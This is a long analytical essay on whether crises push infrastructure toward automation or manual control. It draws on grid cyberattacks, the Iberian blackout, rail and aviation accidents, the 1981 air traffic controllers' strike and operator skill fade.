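The Ukrainian evidence gives Thomas some support. According to E-ISAC's specialists, the companies' remote access does not seem to have required two-factor authentication. In one case, CISA reported, the intruders began by creating new accounts for themselves, which monitoring could have revealed weeks before the blackout. Of the six Ukrainian organisations that the US team interviewed, only one followed the recommended practice for monitoring control networks, and it was not among the three that lost power. This is weak evidence, since two of the five organisations that did not follow the practice also avoided a blackout.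 Still, the companies had not used all the ordinary security measures available before they had to send crews out in trucks.

E-ISAC's specialists also suggested that the control software ask the operator to confirm each command, or limit each console to one part of the network so that an intruder at one console could not open every breaker. The limit seems more useful. Confirmation adds a human check, but an intruder who has taken over the console might confirm the command unless the request goes to someone elsewhere.

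Aaronson replied to people who relied on protection that no defence works every time, and that it would be "professional malpractice" for utilities to concentrate entirely on protection and not prepare to recover. E-ISAC's specialists expected attackers to change their methods as defences improved, and warned that the measures recommended after the 2015 attack might not be enough for the next one. The Kyiv attack later in 2016 strengthened this argument, because intruders had spent months inside Ukrenergo's network before the power went out.

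Thomas and Aaronson disagreed less than the phrase "a step backward" suggests. Thomas objected to manual operation as a substitute for cyberdefence, and Aaronson wanted both. They differed mostly on how likely the defences were to fail, and so on how much a utility should spend preparing for that failure. Thomas thought that few people could carry out an attack like the one in Ukraine, that most of them were in countries allied with the United States, and that a similar attack on the American grid was unlikely "unless there are other factors involved". War, the case CI Fortify is meant for, is one such factor.

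Eric Spiegel, the chief executive of Siemens USA, raised a different objection. He said that much of the American grid was old and that "a smarter grid will help prevent blackouts". Siemens makes equipment for such grids, so he had a commercial interest in this view, but he also admitted that software and connected devices give attackers more ways in.

Rough arithmetic shows why Spiegel's point is serious. If all 225,000 Ukrainian customers had been without power for the full six hours, they would have lost 1.35 million customer-hours of supply. If remote switching spared each of a utility's million customers one hour of ordinary outages a year, it would make up for a loss of that size in about 16 months. Judged only by hours without power, a smarter grid could be worth having even if it suffered an attack like the one in Ukraine every two years.

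But the arithmetic uses a six-hour outage, and the outage was that short because crews could close the breakers by hand. If the same attack had caused a six-day outage, the loss would have been 32.4 million customer-hours, and the hypothetical utility would have needed more than 32 years to make up for it. Spiegel's argument therefore supports installing remote switching but gives little reason to remove the manual controls underneath it.

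Aaronson asked whether utilities could run by hand in a "degraded state" to keep the power on after an attack. Tom Fanning, the chief executive of the electricity company Southern Co., believed the industry could still run manually. "We used to do it," he said. Marty Edwards, who led the government's industrial cybersecurity team, was more cautious, because a company with equipment spread across several states would find it harder to get people to all of it.

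## The view that crises expose people as too slow or too error-prone

After many emergencies, investigators find that an operator reacted too late or a driver missed a signal, and the proposed remedy is a machine that acts faster or cannot lose concentration. But slowness and error are different problems. Extra staff and better training won't help when an event is over before anyone could decide what to do. If someone had time to act and made a mistake, a machine might prevent the next accident, but so might a second person or a clearer display.

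### Faster than a person can decide

Protective relays must act quickly because a short circuit can knock nearby generators out of step in well under a second. Automatic load shedding is nearly as fast. When power stations fail and the rest cannot meet demand, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. If it drops too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Relays therefore cut off blocks of customers at preset frequencies, starting at 49 hertz in continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50.

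| What acts | Typical time | Does a person decide at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Relay and breaker clearing a short circuit | About a tenth of a second | No |
| Automatic load shedding, once the frequency reaches the preset level | A fraction of a second | No |
| Control-room operator who notices an alarm, works out the cause and sends a command | Usually minutes | Yes |

People still decide how the relays will respond to a fault, but they do so when they choose the settings, often years earlier, and a badly chosen setting takes effect as fast as a good one.

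### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, in some places for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, sets out the findings of the 49 European experts who investigated. The blackout was the first in Europe caused by voltage that was too high.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Spain's operators controlled voltage partly with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. The panel described these as manually operated, which here means that a person had to order each one to connect or disconnect, not that a crew had to visit it.

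EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from an American non-profit research institute, counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage on the morning of the collapse, and warned that so many can leave operators with a poorer picture of the grid. In the half hour before the collapse, power flows across the grid swung back and forth in two episodes. The operators cut exports to France and, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), connected 11 more transmission lines. This calmed the swings but also raised the voltage, because a lightly loaded high-voltage line can supply more reactive power than it absorbs. The operators also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the swings. By 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

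In the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that at a typical ratio of 0.203, a 500 MW cut removes about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption, which raises the voltage when it needs to come down.

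At 12:32:57 a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada because of high voltage. The plants behind it had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr, so their loss pushed the voltage up further. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected, and within two more seconds plants supplying another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces. Each loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of the European grid, and five seconds later their last link to France disconnected.

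No operator could have stopped this by ordering reactors to connect one at a time. Albustami and Taha report that the panel concluded manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only self-adjusting equipment could have limited the voltage rise, such as generators with automatic voltage control or STATCOMs, which are electronic devices that respond within hundreds of milliseconds.

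But automatic equipment also drove the collapse. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some relays disconnected plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some did so instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the collapse, because it was designed for too little generation and falling frequency. Disconnecting customers can make high voltage worse, as EPRI notes. The blackout is therefore good evidence that a grid needs fast voltage control, but not that machines handle unfamiliar emergencies better than people do.

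The operators had not made a mistake in calming the swings, either. They followed a protocol agreed with their French counterparts, and it worked as intended. Some of the slowness arose outside the control room. Renewable plants could have helped control the voltage if Spain had required it, and the grid operator had already asked for that change and was waiting for approval, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from a British energy research centre.

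The panel's recommendations, which are voluntary, favoured more automatic control, but accounts differ on how firmly. Power Magazine reports a recommendation that grid operators put shunt reactors under automatic control. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a weaker call to analyse the matter in detail and consider a common European approach "where appropriate".

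The panel also wanted grid operators and power producers to train together for restoration at least every three years, and to have at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public networks. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid had failed, and some companies had lost their voice links. Restoring the grid took hours, so people had time to make decisions, and they needed to talk to one another.

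### A missed red signal

In the collision at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, the commuter train's engineer (driver) had time to stop but made an error. On 12 September 2008, the Metrolink train passed a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that text messages had distracted the engineer. It also blamed the lack of a system that would have stopped the train.

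Positive train control tracks a train's position and speed and calculates the distance it needs to stop. If the engineer doesn't brake in time, the system does. It makes up for the engineer's lapses in attention without replacing the engineer, who still drives the train.

About a month after the collision, Congress required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain highly toxic chemicals. The railroads had to equip thousands of locomotives, obtain radio spectrum and make their systems work with one another's trains. Most were going to miss the deadline, so in October 2015 Congress moved it to the end of 2018, with extensions to the end of 2020 for railroads that had made enough progress. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was working on all 57,536 required route miles.

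Railroads finished putting positive train control into operation 12 years after the law requiring it and five years after the original deadline. In May 2015, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. The NTSB concluded that positive train control would have prevented the accident.

### Accidents blamed on automation or thin crews

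Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond correctly. The NTSB found that the company had not properly considered how they would cope with several alarms at once. The pilots were slower than Boeing had assumed, but they were responding to an emergency that the software had created.

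US regulators cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. They kept its MCAS software but gave pilots more control over it. MCAS now had to compare readings from two sensors, activate only once for each high reading, and never push harder than pilots could counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

In July 2013, an unattended oil train rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Its only crew member had parked it for the night and set too few hand brakes. Firefighters who put out a fire on the locomotive shut down its engine, which caused the air brakes holding the train to slowly lose pressure. Within weeks, Canada required at least two crew members on trains carrying dangerous goods.

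In the United States, the accident led to a much longer argument over crew size. In 2016 the FRA proposed requiring at least two people on most trains, but admitted it had no conclusive data on whether one-person crews were less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, partly because a crew rule might hold back automation. A court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and in April 2024 the FRA issued a final rule requiring two people on most trains. The rule took effect that June, and railroads challenged it in court.

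### Whether the official cause decides the reform

These cases suggest the hypothesis that reform adds automation when investigators blame a person, and adds people when they blame automation or a lack of staff. Chatsworth and the 737 MAX seem to fit, but the dates are hard to reconcile with it.

Congress passed the train control law about 15 months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Chatsworth. News of the text messages had come out within weeks of the collision, so an informal finding may have helped the law pass. But the NTSB had been recommending automatic train control for decades, and a rail safety bill was already before Congress when the collision brought the existing proposal the votes it needed.

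Canada acted on crew size about a year before its investigators reported on Lac-Mégantic, and they could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. The FRA proposed a crew rule in 2016, withdrew it in 2019 and adopted one in 2024, all without any change in that finding. Its position shifted with the administration in Washington. Unions could persuade the administrations in office in 2016 and 2024, while the one in 2019 gave more weight to the railroads' case for automation.

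The Iberian dispute shows another limit. According to Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, a Spanish government report faulted the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Red Eléctrica (2026) replied that it "did not fail" and that some power stations had absorbed too little reactive power. EPRI's review stressed how little automatic switching the Spanish grid had. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for that review, and because they have power stations, they had an interest in attention falling on the grid. The expert panel declined to assign liability.

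All of them nevertheless agreed that voltage control had been inadequate. They disagreed about who should have provided it, but the answer matters more for who pays than for whether the new equipment will be automatic. In November 2025, four months before the panel's final report, Spain issued a decree ordering the system operator to review how the grid responds to rapid voltage changes, according to *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) by CNMC, the Spanish energy regulator.

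Four cases chosen because they are well known can't establish a general rule, but they are enough to reject the strong version of the hypothesis. An official finding can give reformers an argument and help shape the details of a reform, as the finding about the faulty sensor did for the 737 MAX. But whether a crisis leads to automation or manual control seems to depend more on which remedy is already available, who is pressing for it and whether a person could have acted in time. On that last point, the case for automation is stronger for Iberia than for Chatsworth, where a second person in the cab might also have noticed the signal.

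### Cyber defence at machine speed

Unlike the 2015 cyberattacks, which gave people a reason to return to Ukraine's substations, attacks that use AI may lead defenders to take people out of some decisions. On 30 November 2026 CISA warned that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", tools in which large language models carry out stages of an intrusion, against US government bodies and critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, CISA said the tools let attackers work at "greater speed and scale" but did not change their methods or the weaknesses they exploited. The agency had responded to numerous incidents but did not say how many.

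Earlier that month, the FBI had warned in an alert about one such tool, ARTEX, that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, the kind an administrator has, in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. That is alarming for a security team, but three hours is more than 280 times the 38 seconds in which Spain's operators ran out of options. A person can decide to disconnect a network in three hours, provided the alarm reaches someone who is awake and authorized to do it.

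Scale may be a harder problem than speed. The FBI said that ARTEX let people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that during a surge in attacks, victims may struggle to hire outside specialists to investigate and repair the damage. If so, the shortage of defenders would give security teams a reason to automate even where a person could act fast enough.

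The attackers' speed can make them easier to detect. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects the tools to run into decoys because they currently favour speed over stealth. CISA likewise advised defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity. Software is well suited to spotting these, and a quick warning gives people more time to respond.

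Governments want faster cyber defence. TechRepublic's *Five Eyes Warns AI Could Speed Cyberattacks Within Months* reported that the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have said advanced AI could speed up defence as well as attack. In its October 2026 strategy, CISA promises to invest in tools for real-time decisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*. Neither the agencies' statement nor the strategy calls for infrastructure operators to let software disconnect a control system without approval.

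In its November alert, which warns about speed, CISA tells organisations to name the people authorised to contain an attack and to practise their response plans. The response still has to wait for a person, but naming that person in advance removes the delay of finding somebody with the authority to act, which can be much of the delay in an emergency. The advice also leaves room for automation, because the same person could approve certain automatic responses beforehand.

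Whether to wait for a person depends largely on the cost of false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that software which disconnects a utility's control system at the first sign of intrusion prevents an average of $2m of damage a year, and that each false alarm costs $100,000 in call-outs and lost remote control. A person who checks first is slower and prevents only $1.6m of damage, but rejects nine in ten false alarms. With two false alarms a year, the software saves $1.8m and the person saves $1.58m, before subtracting the cost of the software or the person. With 20, the software saves nothing and the person saves $1.4m. The person becomes the better choice above about four and a half false alarms a year.

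If a false alarm locked an office laptop, costing $1,000, and the other figures stayed the same, the person would become the better choice only at about 440 false alarms a year. A utility could reasonably let software lock laptops and suspend accounts immediately, but leave the decision to disconnect its control system to a named person. An attacker who learned what triggered an automatic disconnection could set it off deliberately and cut the utility's dispatchers off from the grid.

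## How quickly machines can replace missing workers

Machines can make up for a shortage of workers only if they arrive before it ends. California's tomato growers had machines in time because the harvester was already on sale. The 1981 US air traffic controllers' strike is a harder test because no machine could do a controller's job. Conditions otherwise favoured automation, since the government paid for the equipment, did not intend to take the strikers back, and had a large modernisation plan ready within six months.

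### Two-thirds of the controllers gone

On 3 August 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost about 11,400 of its 17,272 controllers to a strike. President Reagan's government gave them 48 hours to return and dismissed those who stayed out. The FAA could still handle between 75% and 83% of the pre-strike airline schedule, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation from the strike's first two months.

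Each controller watches a block of airspace, called a sector, on a screen. The controller tells pilots by radio when to change course or height, and hands each aircraft to a colleague when it leaves the sector. By 1981 computers labelled the aircraft on the screen and sent flight plans from one sector to the next, but a person still decided how to keep the aircraft apart. Government officials claimed that they had enough technology to do without the strikers. Hamlin (1985) tested that claim in *Technology as Strikebreaker*, a master's thesis based largely on government reports and congressional hearings, and found that the government had managed without the strikers mostly by other means.

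The FAA first cut the number of flights. It limited airlines to 75% of their normal operations, halved traffic at 23 major airports, and barred most small aircraft from flying under instrument rules, under which controllers must keep aircraft apart. It later relaxed the limits on major airports and small aircraft. In the year from October 1981, the FAA's long-distance control centres handled 25% fewer private flights than the year before, and 6% fewer airline flights.

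The FAA also spread the remaining flights evenly over the day. Airlines preferred to fly in the morning and evening, and the agency had staffed its control rooms for those peaks. Its administrator, J. Lynn Helms, estimated that covering them took 2,000 to 3,000 more controllers than a level schedule would. Without the peaks, one controller could take over sectors that two or more had shared.

The FAA then found more people. Just over 1,000 managers who had once been controllers had requalified in the months before the strike, which both sides had expected for at least two years. About 3,000 supervisors began to direct traffic full-time, and the armed forces lent about 800 controllers. The FAA also closed 70 of its quieter towers and moved their staff to busier places. Everyone worked 60-hour weeks in August, and most still worked 48 hours a week in September. Controllers now handled traffic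 for at least six hours of each shift, up from three and a half to four before the strike.

Rough arithmetic suggests that these measures explain most of what the FAA achieved. Before the strike, the FAA would have had about 64,800 hours of traffic handling a day if all 17,272 controllers worked 3.75 hours each. Afterwards, the 5,872 controllers who stayed and the managers, supervisors and military controllers numbered about 10,700. At six hours each, they could supply about 64,000 hours a day. If the original 17,272 already included the supervisors, the post-strike total falls to about 46,000 hours, or 71% of the pre-strike figure. Neither post-strike total includes the extra days people worked each week.

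Computers did help schedule the flights. They also broke down less often, which the NTSB, according to Hamlin, attributed to their having fewer aircraft to track and to the FAA's restrictions on software changes. The worker shortage therefore made the FAA more cautious about new software, at least at first.

A confidential NASA scheme received 54 reports of controllers' errors in August 1980 and 24 in August 1981. This is weak evidence that the system was as safe as before, because fewer aircraft were flying, controllers kept them farther apart, and some controllers may have been too busy to report minor errors. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure. A person still had to approve each change of course, but often had no backup. Supervisors who were directing traffic themselves could no longer relieve a controller who fell ill or had too many aircraft to handle.

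### A plan for fewer controllers

The FAA released its National Airspace System Plan in January 1982, soon after the controllers' strike, but the review behind it must have started before they walked out, because Helms ordered it when he took office and it took ten months. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* (1982), written for Congress, concluded that forecasts of rising traffic had largely driven the FAA's choice of technology and its schedule. AT&T's switch to dial telephones also came soon after a strike but was not caused by it.

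The FAA did expect the plan to shrink the workforce. *Improving the Air Traffic Control System* (Lewis, 1983), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reports the FAA's projection that the number of controllers would fall by 30%, from 23,257 in 1983 to 16,282 in 2000. (This count covers more kinds of staff than the NTSB's.) The FAA also projected that flights handled per employee at the long-distance centres would more than double between 1981 and 2000.

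These gains were too distant to help with the strike. The FAA planned to install new computers in the mid-1980s that would run the existing software, then add software in the 1990s that took over more of the controllers' routine work. Helms told employees in FAA World's *National Airspace System Plan* (1982), a special issue of the staff magazine, that work on the control rooms serving airports wouldn't really begin for another ten years. He added that nobody should fear losing their job, because the FAA expected to shrink the workforce only as people left.

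Lewis calculated that the whole plan would return 24.3% a year under the FAA's assumptions. But two-thirds of the benefits were savings in the FAA's own running costs, which required it to close hundreds of facilities and employ far fewer people. If it achieved only half of those savings, the government would lose money on the plan. Members of Congress had already resisted closures, partly to protect local jobs. Automation that works can therefore still fail to save labour if the employer can't close the facilities it was meant to replace.

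The Office of Technology Assessment thought the plan's schedule might be too ambitious and noted that the plan included no analysis to support the savings expected from automation. Some experts the office consulted also doubted that people could step in effectively if such a highly automated system failed.

### The Advanced Automation System

The main part of the plan was the Advanced Automation System, which was meant to replace controllers' workstations and the computers behind them. In 1983 the FAA expected it to cost $2.5bn and be finished in 1996. The agency chose IBM to build the system in July 1988, seven years after the strike. By then the FAA's modernisation projects were running three years late on average, according to *Air Traffic Control* (1988), a report by Congress's auditing office, the GAO.

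IBM fell behind schedule within about a year. By 1992 the expected cost had doubled and completion had slipped by six years, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1992), and controllers were still using 20-year-old equipment. In April 1994, Li put the cost at $5.9bn in testimony to Congress (*Advanced Automation System*, 1994). The FAA feared that the final cost could reach $7bn and broke up the programme in June.

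The FAA kept parts of the Advanced Automation System (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Advance Automation System*, 1998), although people often describe it as cancelled.

| Part of the system | Intended purpose | Outcome by April 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Communications equipment | Link long-distance centres to radars and weather systems | In use at all the centres |
| Workstations for long-distance centres | Give controllers new screens, consoles and software | Simplified in 1994, with the first due to start work in October 1998 |
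| Workstations for control rooms serving airports | Provide similar equipment for arrivals and departures | Cancelled in 1994, with a separate replacement ordered in 1996 |
| Tower equipment | Automate airport control towers | Abandoned as too expensive |
| New central computers | Add more advanced automation, including help with choosing fuel-saving routes | Cancelled in 1994, though work on the route software continued elsewhere |

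IBM and its successors finished only the simplest part as planned. The simplified workstations were closer in design to the ones controllers already had, so they modernised the job without replacing the controllers. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General put total spending at about $2.6bn, excluding FAA staff salaries, and estimated that about $1.5bn of it was lost.

Software caused much of the trouble. The FAA had required the most important parts to work 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of failure a year. IBM tried to meet this requirement with a very complicated design, and by 1994 its programmers had to rewrite each line of code for the main workstations an average of once. The FAA later allowed up to five minutes of failure a year in the replacements. A strict limit makes some sense for a system that takes over work from controllers, since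 they may not be able to resume that work quickly when the system stops. But a stricter limit also means the system takes longer to build and test.

This was one badly run project, so it can't show that automation is always slow. The Inspector General's office blamed overambitious plans, weak supervision of IBM and the FAA's indecision about what it wanted. But even good management would not have delivered the system quickly. In the early 1980s the FAA expected to start installing the main workstations in 1990 or 1991, about nine years after the strike. The contract it signed in 1988 moved that date to January 1994.

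### Ten years of training

Meanwhile the FAA replaced its missing controllers with people rather than machines. It cut the initial course from 17 weeks to 11 by postponing radar training for a year. Trainees could now qualify fully as soon as they were ready, instead of after about five years, and those who had learned only some of a control room's sectors could work those sectors alone.

The FAA had hoped to replace the strikers by January 1984. Hamlin reports that in February it employed 13,274 people in air traffic work, but 4,388 of them were trainees or assistants who could not yet control traffic. Most limits on flights had ended by then, so traffic recovered before the workforce did. Experienced controllers covered the shortage by working overtime, which for some was still eight hours a week in autumn 1984, while also training the newcomers.

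The shortage affected the automation too. At an FAA conference in April 1984, a manager from Los Angeles said automation in the air traffic service had "reached a crisis". Specialists were leaving for private companies, and the FAA had cut back on training new ones. Some who stayed were using their own home computers to find faults in the software. Economists raise the same problem, that scarce labour leaves fewer people to install and maintain the machines.

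In September 1988 the FAA had 14,437 controllers, down from 16,244 before the strike, according to GAO's *Problems Facing the Air Traffic Control Work Force*. Traffic had grown every year in between. The number of senior controllers had fallen further, by about 3,300, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. By September 1990 the FAA had 10,800 fully qualified controllers, about 2,400 fewer than before the strike, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991).

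Improvements to the FAA's existing equipment probably made a small contribution to the apparent rise in controllers' productivity. The FAA had also thought before the strike that it employed more controllers than it needed, so some of the staff reduction may have been harmless. But part of the apparent gain came from overwork and from accepting a smaller margin of safety. According to GAO, the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body, compared conditions in 1985 with those it had found in 1981 and judged that the system was not unsafe but no longer provided the same level of safety.

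The FAA's plans changed as well. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) found that in October 1991, ten years after the strike, the FAA was still trying to hire about 700 more people to reach its staffing goal of 18,300. These counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but they don't show the steep decline that the FAA had projected in the early 1980s.

### Living at the control centre

A few COVID-19 infections on one shift could disable an electricity company's control room, because dispatchers need special training. The company can't close the room for cleaning, since it has to match supply to demand every second. The FAA could close a tower for cleaning after a controller tested positive in spring 2020 because flights had fallen so far.

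In March 2020 the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the state's high-voltage grid, housed about three dozen volunteers at its two control centres. They lived there for weeks so that they could not bring the coronavirus in. Several other grid operators did something similar. Federal regulators relaxed the deadlines for renewing dispatchers' certificates, and companies elsewhere relaxed limits on working hours.

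Housing staff on site takes only days to arrange and needs no new software, but volunteers will not live at work for years. If the virus gets in, people who sleep and eat together are likely to catch it together. Splitting them between two sites, as New York did, reduces the chance of everyone falling ill at once.

Companies responded quickly to the pandemic by expanding remote access rather than automation, and many engineers and office workers connected to their employers' networks from home. Companies already had much of the equipment, so they could extend remote access within days or weeks. But it could not replace dispatchers who were too ill to run the grid. Security rules also made it hard for dispatchers to work from home, since North American grid operators have to protect their main control centres physically as well as electronically.

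Remote access is riskier when an engineer can change settings from home than when they can only read measurements, because an intruder who takes over the connection can do the same. In July 2020 CISA and the US National Security Agency warned that more control equipment was becoming reachable over the internet as companies expanded remote operations and adapted to having staff in many places. The intruders who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 had already done considerable damage using remote-access software and genuine login details.

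It is harder to show that pandemic arrangements led to attacks on physical equipment. People often cite the water treatment plant at Oldsmar, Florida, where in February 2021 an operator saw the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, jump to more than 100 times its normal level. The operator reversed it at once. The local sheriff blamed an intruder who had used the plant's remote-access software, but the FBI later said it could not confirm that, and a former city manager attributed the change to an employee's mistake. Someone could easily have misused the software, but the case is little evidence of how often such misuse happened. Remote access almost certainly increased exposure to attack, but it is unclear by how much.

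### The flight cuts of 2025

The US government shut down on 1 October 2025, when Congress failed to agree on funding, and stayed shut for 43 days. Air traffic controllers had to keep working without pay. The FAA was already roughly 3,000 controllers short of its target, and many controllers were working six-day weeks. As the shutdown went on, more of them stayed away from work.

The FAA first slowed traffic wherever a control room was short of staff. On 7 November it began requiring airlines to cut 4% of their flights at 40 major airports. It planned to raise the cut to 10% but stopped at 6% as the shutdown ended, and it lifted the last limits on 17 November.

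The FAA had much less room to stretch its staff in 2025 than in 1981. In 1981 it had staffed for peak traffic, so it could raise the time controllers spent handling traffic by half or more, and it had requalified managers in advance. In 2025 long weeks were already normal. A service that needs overtime in an ordinary month has little left for an emergency, so it has to cut what it provides sooner.

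AI has not replaced the missing controllers. The FAA has used it to search safety records for places where aircraft come dangerously close, which helps people set the rules but doesn't direct traffic. The modernisation plan that the government announced in May 2025 focused on new radars, radios, communication lines and buildings. The FAA also planned to hire at least 8,900 controllers by the end of 2028. Training more controllers was still its main response to the shortage, more than 40 years after Helms promised a less labour-intensive system.

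In both 1981 and 2025, the FAA cut flights and relied on the remaining controllers to work harder. New York's grid operator couldn't cut service without causing blackouts, so it sheltered its staff. Automation may still come after the emergency, as it did on the flooded farms, but usually to handle growth or save money. The technology that helped in time, such as the FAA's scheduling computers and the remote connections of 2020, was already in place when the workers disappeared, and it worked only because people remained to use it.

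## Whether staff can still run the system by hand

After the December 2015 attack, Ukraine's electricity companies could fall back on manual controls and staff who knew how to use them. Running the grid by hand also takes enough crews, a way to get them to the substations, and working telephones or radios.

The attack led the US energy regulator, FERC (2017), to study how eight organisations that run parts of the North American grid would recover from a blackout if they lost SCADA at the same time. All eight said they could do it, but more slowly. FERC relied on their documents and on interviews, and did not test their answers by switching off a control system. It had also picked organisations that it thought competent, many with experience of blackouts or hurricanes. Ordinary utilities might have given less reassuring answers, so the study is most useful for its detailed account of the work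 involved in recovering without SCADA.

### Restarting a grid without SCADA

After a blackout, dispatchers first telephone the few power stations that can start without electricity from the grid. These stations send power along a planned chain of lines and substations to larger stations that need outside power to start. Without SCADA, somebody has to stand in each substation on the chain and operate the breakers as the dispatcher reads out instructions. The dispatcher then reconnects customers one block at a time. Each new block slows the generators slightly, so the crew, the dispatcher and the power station's operators have to agree on every step.

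Crews need physical controls to run the system by hand. Many substations have "pistol grip" handles, mechanical switches that open or close a circuit on site. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute called for better recovery plans in 2016. He later said the country must "make sure we don't lose" such controls, Kauffman reports in *The 'MacGyver Project'*. The title is the industry's informal name for its plans to run the grid without digital controls, after a television hero known for improvising.

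Manual operation also takes more people in the control room. FERC found that some organisations would have "pinners" stick coloured pins in a paper diagram to mark which lines were live. Others would enter voltages from the substations into a spreadsheet. Power station staff would watch the grid's frequency and report it by telephone.

Most of the eight organisations expected traffic to delay their crews, and one had arranged for helicopters. When they arrived, crews might find a cot or two but not enough food, water or toilets for a long stay. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours. Some organisations had backup generators and fuel contracts, but one warned that the fuel trucks might be parked behind garage doors that needed electricity to open.

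The organisations worried most about communications. Mobile networks could be overloaded, and satellite telephones have a delay and might not have enough capacity if everyone used them at once. Several organisations therefore preferred their own radio systems. If a cyberattack had caused the blackout and they weren't sure the attack was over, some would keep the areas they had restored separate from one another, so that a second attack would be less likely to black out the whole region again.

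### How skills fade

Equipment can still work after years without use, but operators lose skills they don't practise. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the process swing above and below the target. After years of watching a machine do this work, an operator may have lost this skill, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

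Operators also lose their understanding of the process. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by changing something and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators need to know the plant's current state too. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over suddenly from a machine doesn't have that time.

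Some people were already concerned in 1983 that automated plants relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skill. Staff turnover alone can cause much of the loss of skill. If a utility runs its system by hand during one emergency and 8% of the staff who took part leave each year, about 43% of them would still work there after ten years and 19% after 20 years.

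Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them time on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she also wanted operators to practise general strategies for solving problems. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training, because its operators get so little practice at work. That spending is hard to justify to a finance director when the system appears never to fail.

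Bainbridge drew on studies of operators but did not measure how quickly their skills fade, and her argument applies to some grid work more than others. Turning a switch handle is much easier than steadying a chemical process, and most people could probably relearn it in an afternoon. Knowing which breaker to close next, or what to do when the voltage is wrong, is harder. One of FERC's organisations expected to send power-line maintenance and construction workers to read substation meters. After practising a restoration without SCADA, it decided to give them regular refresher training.

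### Crews, sites and hours

If every site needs one visit from a crew, the time required is the number of sites times the hours per visit, including driving, divided by the number of crews.

| Illustrative case | Sites | Hours per visit | Crews | Time to visit every site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small utility | 50 | 2 | 20 | 5 hours |
| Large, highly automated utility | 500 | 2 | 40 | 25 hours |
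| The same large utility with more crews | 500 | 2 | 125 | 8 hours |

The large utility has ten times as many sites as the small one but only twice as many crews, which remote control makes possible. If its substations had only eight hours of battery power, its 40 crews would reach 160 of the 500 before the batteries ran out. Reaching all of them would take 125 crews. FERC's organisations did not expect to visit every substation, and they knew which ones mattered most. But the formula leaves out sleep, blocked roads and second visits, which would increase the number of crews needed.

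If SCADA stays down, some sites may need a person there all the time. Covering one post for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once holidays, sickness and training are included, so 500 posts would need about 2,500 people. Most of FERC's organisations planned 12-hour shifts, which would let two people cover a post if neither took a day off. A thousand people could then staff all 500 posts, but probably not for more than a week or two.

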